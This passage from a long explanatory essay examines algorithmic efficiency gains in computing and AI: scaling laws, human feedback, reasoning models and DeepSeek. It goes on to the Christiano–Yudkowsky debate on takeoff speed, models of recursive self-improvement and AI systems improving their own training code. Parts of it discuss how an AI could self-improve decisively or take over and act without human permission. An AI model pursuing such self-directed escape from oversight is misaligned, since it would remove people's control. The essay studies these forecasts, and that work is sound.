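A developer with a fixed computing budget can train a large model on a little text or a smaller one on more text. Training computation is roughly 6 × *N* × *D*, where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the amount of text, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). In 2020 researchers at OpenAI recommended spending most of any increase in computation on a larger model. Under their rule, a developer with 100 times the computation would train a model about 29 times as large on about 3.5 times as much text. In 2022 a team at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) found that both should grow by the same factor, which is 10 in this example. They demonstrated this with Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model that outperformed their earlier 280-billion-parameter model while using about the same training computation.

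The OpenAI team went wrong partly because they worked with small models and didn't count some of the parameters. At the sizes they tested, the two rules give almost the same efficiency, and the difference becomes large only in bigger models. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* estimates that the mistake reduced efficiency 3.7-fold by 2023, if developers actually followed the rules, which is unclear for many models. Smaller models are also cheaper to run, which this figure doesn't include.

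Developers followed a poor rule for two years, even though any of them with enough computing power could have checked it. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that the mistake mattered little until training runs became huge, and that checking the rule meant paying for several very large runs. So the mistake went unnoticed for only a short time after correcting it became valuable, much as Christiano would expect.

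### Human feedback

In early 2022, OpenAI reported that people preferred answers from InstructGPT, a model with 1.3 billion parameters, to answers from GPT-3, which had 175 billion. The computation needed for an answer is roughly proportional to the number of parameters, so InstructGPT appeared to give better answers with less than a hundredth of the computation.

The difference came from a new stage of training. The developers first trained the model to imitate sample answers written by people. People then ranked several of the model's answers, and a second network learned to predict the rankings. Finally, the developers trained the first model to produce answers that the second network rated highly. Christiano had published an early paper on learning from human preferences as lead author in 2017.

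GPT-3 was a weak baseline in this test because its developers had trained it to continue text, so it might respond to a question with more questions. Imitating the sample answers, already a standard technique, accounted for much of the improvement. The small version of InstructGPT stored less knowledge than GPT-3, so it did not have a hundred times more knowledge per parameter. It applied its knowledge better to the requests that OpenAI's customers typically sent.

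Still, customers were paying to use GPT-3 at the time, which makes it a better baseline than a brute-force algorithm that nobody ran.

### Reasoning models

In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model. It works through a problem in a long series of written steps before answering. OpenAI trained it to do this with reinforcement learning, which rewards steps that lead to good results.

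Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimates how much more ordinary training GPT-4o would have needed to match o1, a reasoning model probably built on it. On a test of PhD-level science questions, GPT-4o would have needed about nine times as much. Estimates across several models and tests ranged from 1-fold to 100-fold, with a central estimate of about 10-fold. The reasoning training itself probably added less than 20% to the total amount of training.

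However, reasoning models need more computation each time someone uses them. Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote 10 to 20 times as much text when it used extended reasoning. Epoch AI finds that about half of that model's gain came from the new training and half from the longer reasoning, so part of the computation saved in training is needed later, when people use the model. The gains were large in mathematics but small in creative writing and in guessing where someone took a photo.

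Reasoning models did not cause a sharp break in the overall trend. When Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the trend in leading models up to September 2024, their forecast for the next year was only slightly too low. They do find that progress nearly doubled in speed, from 0.35 to 0.69 units of capability a year. But their best estimate for when it sped up is April 2024, five months before o1 came out, and their method falsely detects an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases. In a field that improves sixfold a year, a tenfold gain equals about 15 months of progress.

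### DeepSeek

In December 2024 DeepSeek released V3, a language model that came close to the best American models without a reasoning stage. Josephson reports that its final training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time on Nvidia's H800, a version of the H100 with slower connections that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. DeepSeek assumed a rent of $2 an hour and put the cost at $5.6 million, excluding salaries, earlier research and failed experiments. Meta had used about 30.84 million hours on the more powerful H100, 11 times as many as V3 took, to train the largest Llama 3.1, which it released in July 2024.

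Whether this was ahead of the trend depends on the comparison. At sixfold a year, efficiency would roughly double in the five months between the two releases, and at MIRI's catch-up rates it would improve three- to sixfold. An 11-fold gain is well above either, but Llama 3.1 may have been unusually inefficient. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, compared V3 with American models from about a year earlier. He thought that efficiency was improving fourfold a year and that V3 was somewhat weaker than those models, so a cost eight times lower would have been normal. Anthropic competes with DeepSeek, and Amodei was arguing for stricter controls on chip exports to China, but Epoch AI also finds DeepSeek's progress fairly easy to explain, especially if the company used distillation.

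Josephson attributes DeepSeek's gains to a design that activates only part of the network for each word, a form of attention that needs less memory, and arithmetic with fewer digits. The MIT team estimates that the first gives about a twofold improvement.

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model based on V3 that performed about as well as o1. A week later, Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting its value by about $590 billion, a record at the time. Investors feared that AI companies would need fewer chips. But DeepSeek had published V3's training hours a month earlier, and the market had barely reacted until R1 became famous in January. By mid-2025, Nvidia's shares had passed their previous high. Developers had used their efficiency gains to train better models and bought even more chips.

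The price of using a reasoning model also dropped. R1 cost $2.19 per million tokens of output, compared with $60 for o1. At the end of January, OpenAI released o3-mini, a smaller reasoning model, at $4.40 per million. Customers who needed a reasoning model could suddenly save a lot of money, although OpenAI had announced o3-mini before R1 came out.

Another efficiency result moved share prices in March 2026. Google said its TurboQuant technique reduced the memory needed for one part of running a language model at least sixfold. Bloomberg's *AI Breakthrough From Google Exposes Divide in Memory Chip Stocks* reports a two-day fall in the shares of memory-chip makers. Samsung's shares soon recovered, while shares in flash-memory makers, which had risen several-fold in the preceding months, kept falling. TurboQuant makes models cheaper to run rather than to train, and Google's researchers had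 described it in a paper almost a year earlier. As with DeepSeek, share prices moved when investors noticed the technical advance, which can be long after it was made.

### When the revenue came

The Transformer's clearest gain in efficiency came in 2017, but OpenAI's revenue did not reach $1 billion a year until 2023. Press reports put it at an annual rate of $1.3 billion that October, compared with $28 million in all of 2022. This is one of the most sudden jumps in revenue that any algorithm in the survey contributed to. The immediate cause was ChatGPT, which OpenAI launched in November 2022. It combined a Transformer, training from human feedback and a free public website.

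Google may have earned money from Transformers sooner. In October 2019 it began using BERT to interpret searches and said this would affect one in ten English-language searches in the United States. Its search revenue was about $98 billion that year, so a 1% increase would have been worth about $1 billion. Google has not published an estimate of BERT's effect on revenue.

ChatGPT's success was sudden partly because its competitors had kept similar systems private. Google and Anthropic both had chatbots in 2022 and released them in March 2023. Without OpenAI, the public would probably have had a good chatbot within a year or so. Most of the technology already existed, and revenue jumped when a company turned it into a product.

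Reasoning models made money faster. Anthropic released an early version of Claude Code, a programming assistant, with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. By November its revenue had reached an annual rate of $1 billion. Programmers were already paying for AI assistants, so reasoning explains only part of this revenue. Reasoning may also have saved a lot in training costs. If a leading training run cost $100 million in 2024, a run ten times larger would have cost $1 billion, and several companies would have had to pay for one. The cost of generating longer answers offset some of that saving.

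### The scorecard for AI training

The trend row is again based on hardware improving by 40% a year. Any second figure in the row also includes software progress, at 23% a year for the Transformer and sixfold a year for the later cases.

| Criterion | Transformer (2017) | Chinchilla (2022) | Human feedback (2022) | Reasoning models (2024) | DeepSeek-V3 (2024) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Growth | Pass: the gain grows with training computation | Pass: the gain grows with training computation | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
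| Speed-up | Probably fail: 3- to 77-fold at 2017 sizes, depending on the comparison | Fail: 3.7-fold by 2023 | Unclear: over 100-fold, but against a model not trained for the task | Fail: about 10-fold, with more computation per answer | Fail: 11-fold against Llama 3.1 |
| Single advance | Pass | Pass | Probably fail: several steps since 2017 | Unclear: new training and longer reasoning contribute about equally | Fail: several techniques |
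| Trend | Unclear: up to 13 years, or 8 | Fail: about 4 years | Unclear: 14 years if the comparison is fair | Fail: 7 years, or about 1 | Fail: 7 years, or about 1 |
| Economic impact | Unclear: six years for OpenAI, possibly two for Google | Unclear: no separate estimate | Probably pass from 2022, fail from 2017 | Probably pass: about a year, with shared credit | Unclear: lower prices, but other companies were cutting theirs |
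| Viability (weaker) | Pass, if the extrapolation to 2023 is roughly right | Fail | Pass: chatbots for the general public | Probably pass: longer programming tasks | Fail: it matched existing abilities |

Training on human feedback comes closest to meeting both the speed and revenue criteria. It qualifies if the reader accepts GPT-3 as the baseline, treats InstructGPT as a single advance and counts the time from 2022. Counted from 2017, the technique took about six years to reach $1 billion in annual revenue, the same time the Transformer took at OpenAI.

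## Why clear examples are scarce, and whether the reasons apply to AI

None of the candidates passes every criterion. At least six possible reasons could explain this, and they have different implications for AI. If jumps are rare because most standard problems already have nearly perfect algorithms, that is little evidence about machine learning, which has no such algorithms. If they are rare because many well-paid people find the small gains first, jumps should be rare in AI today too.

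### Problems that run out of room

Sorting is one of the most common tasks in computing, but it never had a noticeable algorithmic jump because fast and slow programs for it appeared at the same time. Sorting a list by comparing its items takes at least about *n* log *n* comparisons. In 1945, when almost no computers existed, John von Neumann wrote a program that needed only about that many. Konrad Zuse wrote a slower program, which took about *n*² comparisons, in Germany the same year.

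The LessWrong commenter thought that most important problems similarly run out of room for improvement. He guessed that a typical problem has at most two large jumps ever. On this view, jumps should come early and then stop, which roughly fits how improvements to textbook algorithms have slowed.

He expected more jumps in neglected problems. A problem can stay neglected because it is slow to solve. Nobody builds a product around a calculation that takes a week, so few people need it and few try to speed it up. A neglected problem might therefore turn out to be valuable once somebody solves it.

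In a later online discussion, Christiano guessed that about 10% of progress on problems people care about comes from big jumps and 90% from fairly smooth improvement, measured on a logarithmic scale. By that estimate, if algorithms for a problem have improved a millionfold in total, jumps would on average account for only a factor of four. He thinks researchers usually find a decent algorithm soon after they take up a problem and then improve it slowly.

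But a lack of room for improvement can't explain why solvers for integer programming and satisfiability improved mostly in steps much smaller than a hundredfold. Neither problem has a known fast method for the worst case, and the software kept improving for decades.

AI resembles solvers more than sorting in this respect. Nobody has proved how much computation it takes to learn a language, and the human brain may do it with far less than today's methods use. One rough estimate puts a brain's computation over a lifetime at 3 × 10^23 operations, while training some leading models has taken more than 10^26. The estimate for the brain could easily be wrong by a factor of a hundred, and the models learn many more facts than any person. Still, AI training may have room for a hundredfold speed-up.

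### Many people looking for small gains

Christiano's main explanation is a pattern he described in 2021, that large gains are rare where many people have already searched. When many teams compete, somebody usually finds and sells each easy improvement before anyone can combine several into one large gain.

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) used AlphaGo as a test case in their debate. Yudkowsky argued that it added little to existing AI technology and still broke the trend in the strength of Go programs. Christiano replied that individual programmers had set the earlier standard, so a large laboratory could leap ahead, and that even this leap amounted to only a few years of progress. He admitted that he didn't know the history in much detail. The case fits his explanation, but he didn't compare progress with spending year by year, which would have been a better test.

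More generally, he would be surprised if a project produced something worth far more than the research cost, although a tenfold return wouldn't surprise him in a case picked because it succeeded. He would find it crazy for someone to spend $1 billion and then earn $100 billion a year.

Yudkowsky answered that total spending matters less than where people spend it. Companies were investing billions in better software when AlphaGo appeared, but no other team as large as AlphaGo's, with comparable hardware, was building a system like it. He used the investor Peter Thiel's term "secrets" for useful facts that people could discover but are not yet widely known. In his view, *Takeoff speeds* assumes that no such secrets will remain in AI by the time it becomes powerful. He said that a world without secrets would have had vaccine factories ready before Covid-19, because investors would have worked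 out how valuable the factories would be in a pandemic.

The history of CPLEX gives him some support. Published methods can evidently go unused for decades even in a market with serious customers, though the average gain in that case was tenfold.

AI research has become much more crowded since 2021, when Christiano estimated spending at around $10 billion a year and expected it to reach trillions. Most developers are improving Transformers, so they would probably soon find any modest change to a Transformer that produces a large gain. This crowding gives much less reason to expect early warning of a different way of learning that only a few people are studying.

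### Fast parts in slow products

Suppose a calculation takes 20% of a program's running time. By Amdahl's law, making the calculation a hundred times faster makes the whole program only about 1.25 times faster, because the other 80% takes as long as before.

The same arithmetic applies outside computing. Yudkowsky said that designing a vaccine already takes only a day and that most of the delay is bureaucratic. If everything after the design takes a year, designing the vaccine in an hour instead of a day shortens the whole process by less than 0.3%.

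If this explanation is right, large practical gains should occur only where one calculation took nearly all the time, as it did in Janine Connes's work on planetary spectra but not in UPS's deliveries.

The law also limits how much a better growth rate can speed up a Transformer, in which the number of comparisons between words grows with the square of the text's length. In a network as wide as GPT-3, reading 2,048 tokens at a time, these comparisons take only about 1–3% of the arithmetic, so eliminating them would speed up the network by at most about 3%. They would take about half the arithmetic at 100,000 tokens and about 90% at a million, where eliminating them would make the network roughly ten times faster.

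However, a slow part takes up a larger share of the running time as engineers speed up everything around it. If one routine accounts for 99.9% of the running time, making it a thousand times faster speeds up the whole program about 500-fold. This is close to the commenter's scenario, in which only one crucial sub-problem remains. Amdahl's law makes jumps unlikely while a system has several bottlenecks, but it allows a very large jump when a single bottleneck is left.

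### Slow adoption

Even a sudden technical gain can look gradual in economic data if customers take years to use it. The delay should be longest where users need new equipment or official approval. The grid operator PJM took six years after the release of the optimization software CPLEX 6.5 to change its electricity market, while Napster spread within two years.

Yudkowsky accepts that adoption is slow. He expects regulation and bureaucracy to keep useful AI from having much effect on world output until an AI arrives that can act without anyone's permission. But in his view, this delay would remove the economic warning without slowing the AI itself. Christiano objected that AI could still improve factories, solar panels, robots and computer chips, and that some countries would probably allow it.

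Yudkowsky and Christiano also discussed Codex, OpenAI's 2021 programming model. Christiano suggested that its revenue might quickly reach some level below $10 million a year and then double annually. Even starting from $10 million in 2022, revenue would reach only $80 million in 2025. Claude Code, a later product in the same market, reached $1 billion in annualized revenue in November 2025. Yudkowsky had not forecast this, and said he would not be surprised if Codex stagnated for five years. But he also said that if he had to bet on a sudden jump in income, he would choose a lightly regulated business like this one.

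AI companies can adopt their own discoveries even faster, because a company that finds a better training method can use it in its next training run without persuading any customers. Slow adoption may therefore delay AI's effect on hospitals or housing, but it gives little reason to expect AI research itself to speed up gradually.

### Ideas that wait for hardware or data

Gauss had little use for a method that could transform thousands of measurements, because he had no machine to collect them or do the arithmetic. Similarly, researchers had known the basic method for training the neural network AlexNet since the 1980s, but training it also required fast graphics cards and more than a million labelled photographs.

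When an idea comes before the hardware needed to exploit it, its advantage usually grows gradually as computers improve, so the trend looks smooth even if the discovery was sudden. The Transformer's advantage over older networks likewise grew with the size of training runs.

Yudkowsky asked Christiano whether graphs of AI performance would show a jump once Transformers were included. Christiano thought not, partly because Transformers came before people began testing models on the tasks where Transformers help most. On the tasks of the time, the gain from Transformers was significant but not huge compared with the gain from making models larger. Yudkowsky replied that a dangerous new method might also start without a big jump on familiar tasks and then improve much faster on tasks that few people were measuring.

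A new idea may now arrive after everything else it needs, because AI companies have already built very large data centres and collected enormous amounts of text. The explanation accounts for many smooth curves in the past, but in this case it predicts a larger jump.

### Speed-ups that leave no mark

Some jumps may be missing from the record because nobody outside a company or a government knew about them. AT&T kept the details of Karmarkar's program secret, and the early military value of the FFT is still unclear. If so, a better search should find more technical jumps, but it is less likely to find many worth $1 billion a year, since gains that large are hard to keep out of company accounts.

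John Wentworth, who has worked as a programmer, argues in *True Stories of Algorithmic Improvement* that enormous speed-ups are common in ordinary software work. He gives examples from his own experience:

| Task | Change | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Simulating chemical reactions in a cell | Rewriting the program from Python in C, a faster programming language | About 100-fold |
| Multiplying two matrices with 1,000 rows | Using a standard library instead of simple Python code | Over 3,000-fold |
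| Measuring how close a person is to 500 Facebook friends | Reducing *n*⁴ steps to *n*² | About 250,000-fold |
| Finding which words match in two languages | Checking only word pairs that occur in matching sentences | About 9 million-fold, by operation count |
| Searching a database | Adding an index, so the computer need not read every record | Often thousands-fold |

In the word-matching example, each language had 30,000 words, which makes 900 million possible pairs. The old program checked every pair against each of 100,000 sentences, or 90 trillion checks. But a ten-word sentence and its ten-word translation contain only 100 pairs, so checking only the pairs in each sentence takes 10 million checks. Wentworth says the old program was too slow to finish before his class assignment was due, and the new one took less than a second.

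Wentworth claims that a better growth rate is usually either useless in practice or worth a factor of a thousand or more. CPLEX and multigrid show that this claim is too strong for software that experts have already worked on. He also asks readers not to put too much confidence in his general view.

Most of his examples compare a poor program with a method that other people already knew. Database indexes are decades old, so a company that adds one is only catching up. Christiano made a similar distinction when Yudkowsky imagined an AI system that works only after someone mentions the right trick. Christiano expected this to happen all the time in individual projects but not in the leading ones, which have already found the easy gains.

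The savings are also small when the slow program used little computing time. Wentworth once reduced the time for a website recommendation from about a second to less than a hundredth of a second. If the site made a million recommendations a day, the old program would have kept about 12 processor cores busy. At five cents per core-hour, renting them would cost around $5,000 a year. Customers benefited from faster pages, but the speed-up could not have saved the company more than that on computing.

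Slow code also tends to survive where it does little harm. If a database search takes so long that customers give up, a programmer will probably fix it within days. Thousands of such fixes, spread over many companies and years, add to ordinary productivity growth without a visible jump. Meanwhile, programmers keep writing new slow code. A commenter on the post says the usual view is that software has become less efficient on average, because faster hardware lets programmers be less careful.

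Wentworth's examples show that having many users doesn't guarantee good code. He found flaws that slowed code in scikit-learn, a popular free machine-learning library, by a factor of a thousand or more. Its developers don't pay for their users' computing time, whereas an AI company pays for its own training runs, so it has a strong reason to remove this kind of waste. But AI companies publish few details of their best methods, so outsiders might not learn of a jump in training efficiency for months.

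### Whether crude versions make a takeover gradual

Christiano expects a better method to appear first in a crude form, often worse than existing methods, and then to improve faster than they do and overtake them. In an online discussion of the debate, he gave the example that there were many bad cars before there were good ones. A critic replied that crude cars were little help to someone with money in the horse trade. Few people invested in cars while they were bad, which left more room for sudden improvement once people switched.

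The history of the car supports Christiano's view. Karl Benz patented his car in 1886, Ford introduced the Model T in 1908, and the number of horses and mules in the United States did not start to fall until the late 1910s. Anyone in the horse trade had about thirty years of warning. But carmakers had to build factories, and cars needed better roads. Software needs neither, so the time between a crude version and a good one could be much shorter.

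Yudkowsky's strongest example is the nuclear chain reaction, where a tiny change in design can determine whether the reaction grows or dies out. Over 10,000 rounds of fission, the number of neutrons falls about 22,000-fold if each round produces 0.999 times as many as the one before, and rises about 22,000-fold if each produces 1.001 times as many.

Christiano answered that if an AI could improve itself to a decisive level in a day, an earlier one could have done so in a month and would have got there first. This argument holds if the speed of self-improvement rises gradually from one system to the next, but not if the earlier systems can't sustain the process at all, just as a nuclear pile with a multiplication factor of 0.999 can't sustain a chain reaction.

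Only some algorithms are useful in partial or crude form. Splitting a Fourier transform once nearly halves the work, so even part of the FFT is useful. But a method for agreeing on a secret key has little value if eavesdroppers can easily recover the key, even if its design is close to a secure one. The history of algorithms therefore can't settle whether a crude version of a powerful AI would be useful. That depends on whether general intelligence is made of parts that are useful on their own.

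### Two readings of AI research

AI may now be a mature industry in the way that matters for Christiano's argument. Many companies are looking for the same kinds of gain, and most of the individual improvements to the Transformer that the MIT team measured gave less than a twofold gain. Networks such as Mamba, whose computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, have roughly matched Transformers at ordinary lengths but have not brought a hundredfold gain. Perhaps existing designs already achieve most of what is possible with a given amount of data and computing power.

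On the other reading, they match because they share a weakness. Researchers train all of them in much the same way, so comparing them provides little evidence about a method that learns differently. The field has also worked on large language models for less than a decade and has no proof that its methods are close to the best possible. The 2018 commenter believed that many parts of machine learning were still in the wrong complexity class, though he did not claim to know how to improve them.

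He did predict that image-recognition programs would learn to work directly on compressed pictures. Compression concentrates most of the information in a small share of the numbers, so a program could read only the ones it needed. But he expected the benefit to be limited because graphics chips are so fast at processing complete tables of numbers. New methods in AI generally face this obstacle, because companies have bought chips that suit the current methods. A new method may therefore have a better growth rate and still run more slowly at first.

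The crowded-field reading is more convincing for changes to existing models than for new ways of learning, where researchers know neither the best possible method nor how useful a partial version would be. Forecasts based on past trends have also been too cautious at times. In the comments on his debate with Yudkowsky, Christiano wrote that AI was well over five years from a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students, and put the chance of it happening in 2024 at about 1%. Yudkowsky said that a win that year would not surprise him at all. Google DeepMind's system finished one point short of gold in 2024, and systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in 2025. AI reached gold sooner than Christiano expected, but a slightly worse version came first.

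## Whether a fast takeoff needs a single algorithmic jump

The cases so far are evidence about only one route to a fast takeoff, a single large discovery. A fast takeoff could also come from thousands of small improvements to AI, if each one made the next quicker to find. The scarcity of hundredfold discoveries is no evidence against this second route, because it doesn't require one.

AI companies mostly describe their own progress as gradual. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 account of how the company uses its models to develop new ones, says that ideas as important as the Transformer come years apart. In between, researchers scale something up, fix what breaks and repeat. If AI systems take over that work, progress could speed up without another idea that important.

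### Small gains that feed on each other

A simple model shows when such a process speeds up and when it fades. Suppose AI systems do all the research on AI software, using a fixed set of computers. Measure the quality of the software, *S*, by how much research those computers can do in a day, and call the total research done so far *R*. The model has two rules:

*S* = *R*^*r*, and research speed is proportional to *S*.

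The number *r* is how many times software doubles when total research doubles. To double *S*, total research has to grow by a factor of 2^(1/*r*), so each doubling takes 2^(1/*r*) times as much research as the one before. But the AI systems now work twice as fast. Each doubling therefore takes

2^(1/*r*) / 2 = 2^((1 − *r*)/*r*)

times as long as the last. If *r* is 1.5, this is 0.79, and the doublings come faster and faster. If *r* is 0.7, it is 1.35, and progress slows down. The last two columns of the table count time in multiples of the first doubling.

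| *r* | Length of each doubling compared with the last | Time for a hundredfold gain | Time for a millionfold gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1.35 | 18 | 1,075 |
| 1 | 1 | 6.6 | 20 |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 4.9 | 8.2 |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 3.8 | 4.8 |

If *r* is 1.5 and the first doubling takes a year, software becomes a hundred times better in just under four years and another ten thousand times better in the year after that. Mathematically, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 4.85 years. But no single step has to be large, since 35 successive improvements of 2% make a doubling, and each of them would fail the scorecard's speed-up criterion.

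The model ignores, among other things, that people still do much of the research and that companies keep buying computers. Also, *r* cannot stay constant forever, because every task needs some minimum amount of computation. Tom Davidson guesses that AI software could become about ten billion times more efficient before it reached physical limits. That is about 33 doublings, which would allow a very large acceleration before the limits ended it.

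### Estimates of *r*

In an online discussion, Davidson started from an estimate that training efficiency in computer vision had doubled 1.4 times for each doubling of the number of researchers. He then adjusted this figure for a future in which AI does the research on fixed hardware.

| Reason for the adjustment | Running estimate of *r* |
|---|---|
| Starting point: computer vision | 1.4 |
| Better training makes AI more capable as well as cheaper | 2.8 |
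| Developers also improve models after the main training run | 4 |
| Computing power for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| No larger computers arrive, so no new ideas come within reach that way | 1.7 |
| Ideas become harder to find as software nears its limits | 1.2 |

His range ran from 0.4 to 3.6, which includes both a process that soon fades and one far more explosive than that in the table's last row. Most of the adjustments are informed guesses. The first adjustment doubles the estimate, and without it the final figure would fall below 1.

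Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, used figures for language models instead. He assumed that each year software had improved 3.5-fold, while computing power grew fourfold and effective human research 1.6-fold. He guessed that researchers with a tenth of their computing power would work 2.5 times more slowly, which gives computing power a weight of 0.4 and human research a weight of 0.6. Another commenter corrected his calculation. With those weights, total research effort grew 4^0.4 × 1.6^0.6, or about 2.3-fold, a year, so software doubled about 1.5 times for each doubling of effort. If computing power stays fixed and only research labor grows, this ratio falls to 0.6 × 1.5 = 0.9, which is just too low for progress to accelerate.

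Greenblatt accepted the correction, but the result depends on the assumption that doubling training efficiency doubles the amount of research AI can do. Davidson argued that this amount would double about twice, because the AI also becomes more capable. That would raise the result from 0.9 to 1.8. Greenblatt had put the chance of a self-sustaining software loop at about 50%, and after the discussion he leaned towards 60%.

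The value of *r* determines whether the doublings speed up, but not how long the first one takes. In an example quoted by the blog Astral Codex Ten, Davidson supposes that 20,000 good researchers now need two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, to double the quality of AI software. He assumes a doubling will take a hundred times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years, by the time AI can match those researchers. But the computers that trained such an AI could run about 100 million copies of it with a tenth of their capacity. Dividing 4 million researcher-years among 100 million copies gives about two weeks for the doubling, though Davidson says about a month.

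That ignores how much 100 million researchers would get in each other's way, and nobody knows how much this would slow them down. Davidson considers it reasonable to estimate that a thousand researchers achieve only as much as one researcher thinking 16 times as fast. Greenblatt finds that implausible for a group so large.

### Experiments need computers

AI researchers spend much of their time waiting for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* cites an estimate that about 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024 went to experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. A million more AI researchers sharing the same chips might spend most of their time waiting to use them.

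How much this matters depends on whether thinking can replace experiments. Economists often write the speed of such a process as

speed = (½ *C*^*ρ* + ½ *L*^*ρ*)^(1/*ρ*),

where *C* is computing power for experiments, *L* is the amount of thinking, and both start at 1. The halves mean that they begin equally important. As *ρ* approaches zero, the formula becomes the square root of *C* × *L*, so a hundred times as much thinking makes research ten times faster, and there is no upper limit. Astral Codex Ten reports that Davidson uses −0.5 for *ρ*, based on the most similar cases in economics. A hundred times as much thinking then makes research only 3.3 times faster, and even unlimited thinking makes it no more than four times faster.

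Better software raises the limit on how many experiments researchers can run, because each experiment needs less computation. If a new method halves the computation needed to train a model, the same chips can run twice as many training experiments of that kind. Clever researchers may also need fewer experiments because they choose them better. Two economists tried to measure how far thinking and computing power can replace each other in AI research, but their findings were inconclusive.

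Fixed hardware would also make it harder to find ideas that, like the Transformer, help most at large scale. Josephson and his team tested several known improvements on a small, 165-million-parameter language model. Three that work at any size, including a more efficient way of calculating attention, together gave about a 3.5-fold gain. The team estimated the Transformer's gain at 10- to 50-fold for large models, and Josephson suggests that advances of this kind account for perhaps 99% of all efficiency gains. If researchers with fixed hardware could find only improvements that work at any size, a similar set of three would give them less than two doublings of efficiency.

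That experiment used one small model, and the team decided which advances depend on size partly by reading earlier papers. They also left out methods that developers apply after the main training run, such as reinforcement learning. Past advances may also have worked best on large computers because researchers weren't looking for other kinds. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* points out that they had little reason to while their computers kept growing. An AI that had to improve itself on fixed hardware might search for ideas that make better use of small training runs, as university laboratories do today.

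The assumption that hardware stays fixed is also unusually strict. The world's stock of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a shortage of computing power is more likely to slow the feedback than stop it.

### How gradual progress could still count as fast

Davidson's 2023 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy combines growing investment, better chips and better software in one model. It estimates how long AI will take to go from being able to automate 20% of the world's cognitive work, measured by economic value, to being able to automate all of it. Davidson's best guess is that full automation needs 10,000 times as much effective computation (computation multiplied by the quality of the algorithms) as 20% automation.

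A rough calculation that assumed AI gave no help with research put the takeoff interval at eight years. Including that help reduced it to five, and the median over many simulations with different assumptions was about three. In one simulation in ten, the interval was less than ten months. The model includes no discovery of a new kind of AI and no sudden jump in any algorithm. Astral Codex Ten compares this with the side of Mount Everest, which is steep even though it has no sudden jumps.

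Whether Christiano would call it fast depends on how quickly the economy adopts AI. At the start of the three years, AI could add about $10 trillion a year to world output of around $100 trillion, and by the end it could replace all human cognitive work. If businesses used each system as soon as it worked, output might start doubling within a year before it had completed a four-year doubling. But the model ignores delays in using AI. If factories, hospitals and regulators took a decade to adjust, the economy could complete a four-year doubling first, and the same technical progress would count as a slow takeoff.

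More recent forecasts give different probabilities of a large acceleration. Forethought's *How Quick and Big Would a Software Intelligence Explosion Be?*, which Davidson co-wrote, gives a 60% chance that once AI can do all AI research, better software alone would fit more than three years of progress into less than one, and a 20% chance that it would fit in more than ten. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, asked forecasters in 2025 whether the growth of effective computation would triple by 2029. The median expert gave this a 20% chance, and the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave it 8%. These figures are compatible with Forethought's because METR's forecasters also had to consider whether AI would be able to do the research by then.

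### What AI systems have done to algorithms

AI systems already improve the software they run on. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes a system in which language models propose changes to a program. Other software runs and scores each version, and the best ones become the starting point for the next round. The method works wherever a computer can check the result.

Google reported three main savings from AlphaEvolve. A better way of assigning jobs to machines recovered 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing power. A routine for multiplying matrices ran 23% faster, which cut the training time of Gemini models by 1%. This implies that the routine took only about 5% of the training time, so by Amdahl's law, speeding it up could produce only a small overall gain. AlphaEvolve also made one implementation of attention up to 32.5% faster.

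AlphaEvolve's best-known mathematical result improves on Strassen's method after more than fifty years. Applying Strassen's method twice multiplies two 4×4 matrices with 49 multiplications, and AlphaEvolve found a way to do it with 48 when the entries are complex numbers. Applied repeatedly to 4,096×4,096 matrices, the new method uses about 12% fewer multiplications than Strassen's. The discovery was notable but had very little practical effect.

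Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) reports larger gains for some customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger made its models of molecular forces about four times faster. At Google, the system took two days to find better rules for what a computer should keep in its fast memory, work that had taken people months. The update gives no new figure for Gemini's training time.

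Anthropic reports a much larger speed-up. It gives each model it releases some code that trains a small AI and asks the model to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 averaged about a 3-fold speed-up in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview averaged about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person would need four to eight hours to reach 4-fold.

Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold result as a real training speed-up, since it depends on how much waste the starting code contains. Comparing models on the same task is more useful, and suggests that AI has become very good at finding many improvements in unoptimised code.

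AI did less well on code that people had already worked hard to improve. METR researchers asked AI agents to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model that programmers compete to train quickly. The agents found cheap improvements at first, but almost stopped making progress once a run had cost a few thousand dollars. Human work cost about $2,500 for each further 1% of speed, and its returns fell much more slowly. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares such agents to robots that help pick apples but so far reach only the low-hanging fruit. The comparison between agents and people relies on a single run by the agents and on contributors' own reports of their costs.

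Anthropic also gave agents the more open research problem of getting a weaker AI to supervise a stronger one reliably. Two people spent about a week on it and closed 23% of the gap between the weak supervisor's performance and the best possible. A group of agents closed 97% in a combined 800 hours of work, using about $18,000 of computation. But people chose the problem and decided how to score it, and the agents' method did not work as well on full-sized models.

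The Google and Anthropic results all come from the companies' own reports about their products. Both have reasons to publish their successes, and outsiders can't check the savings inside Google's data centres or Anthropic's test code. The NanoGPT test is more independent, but it covers only one task.

### Whether the loop can sustain itself yet

Tom Cunningham and eight other economists multiplied three quantities in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* to judge whether these improvements amount to a self-sustaining acceleration. If the product is greater than 1, progress speeds up even with no extra people or chips. This product corresponds to *r* in the simple model.

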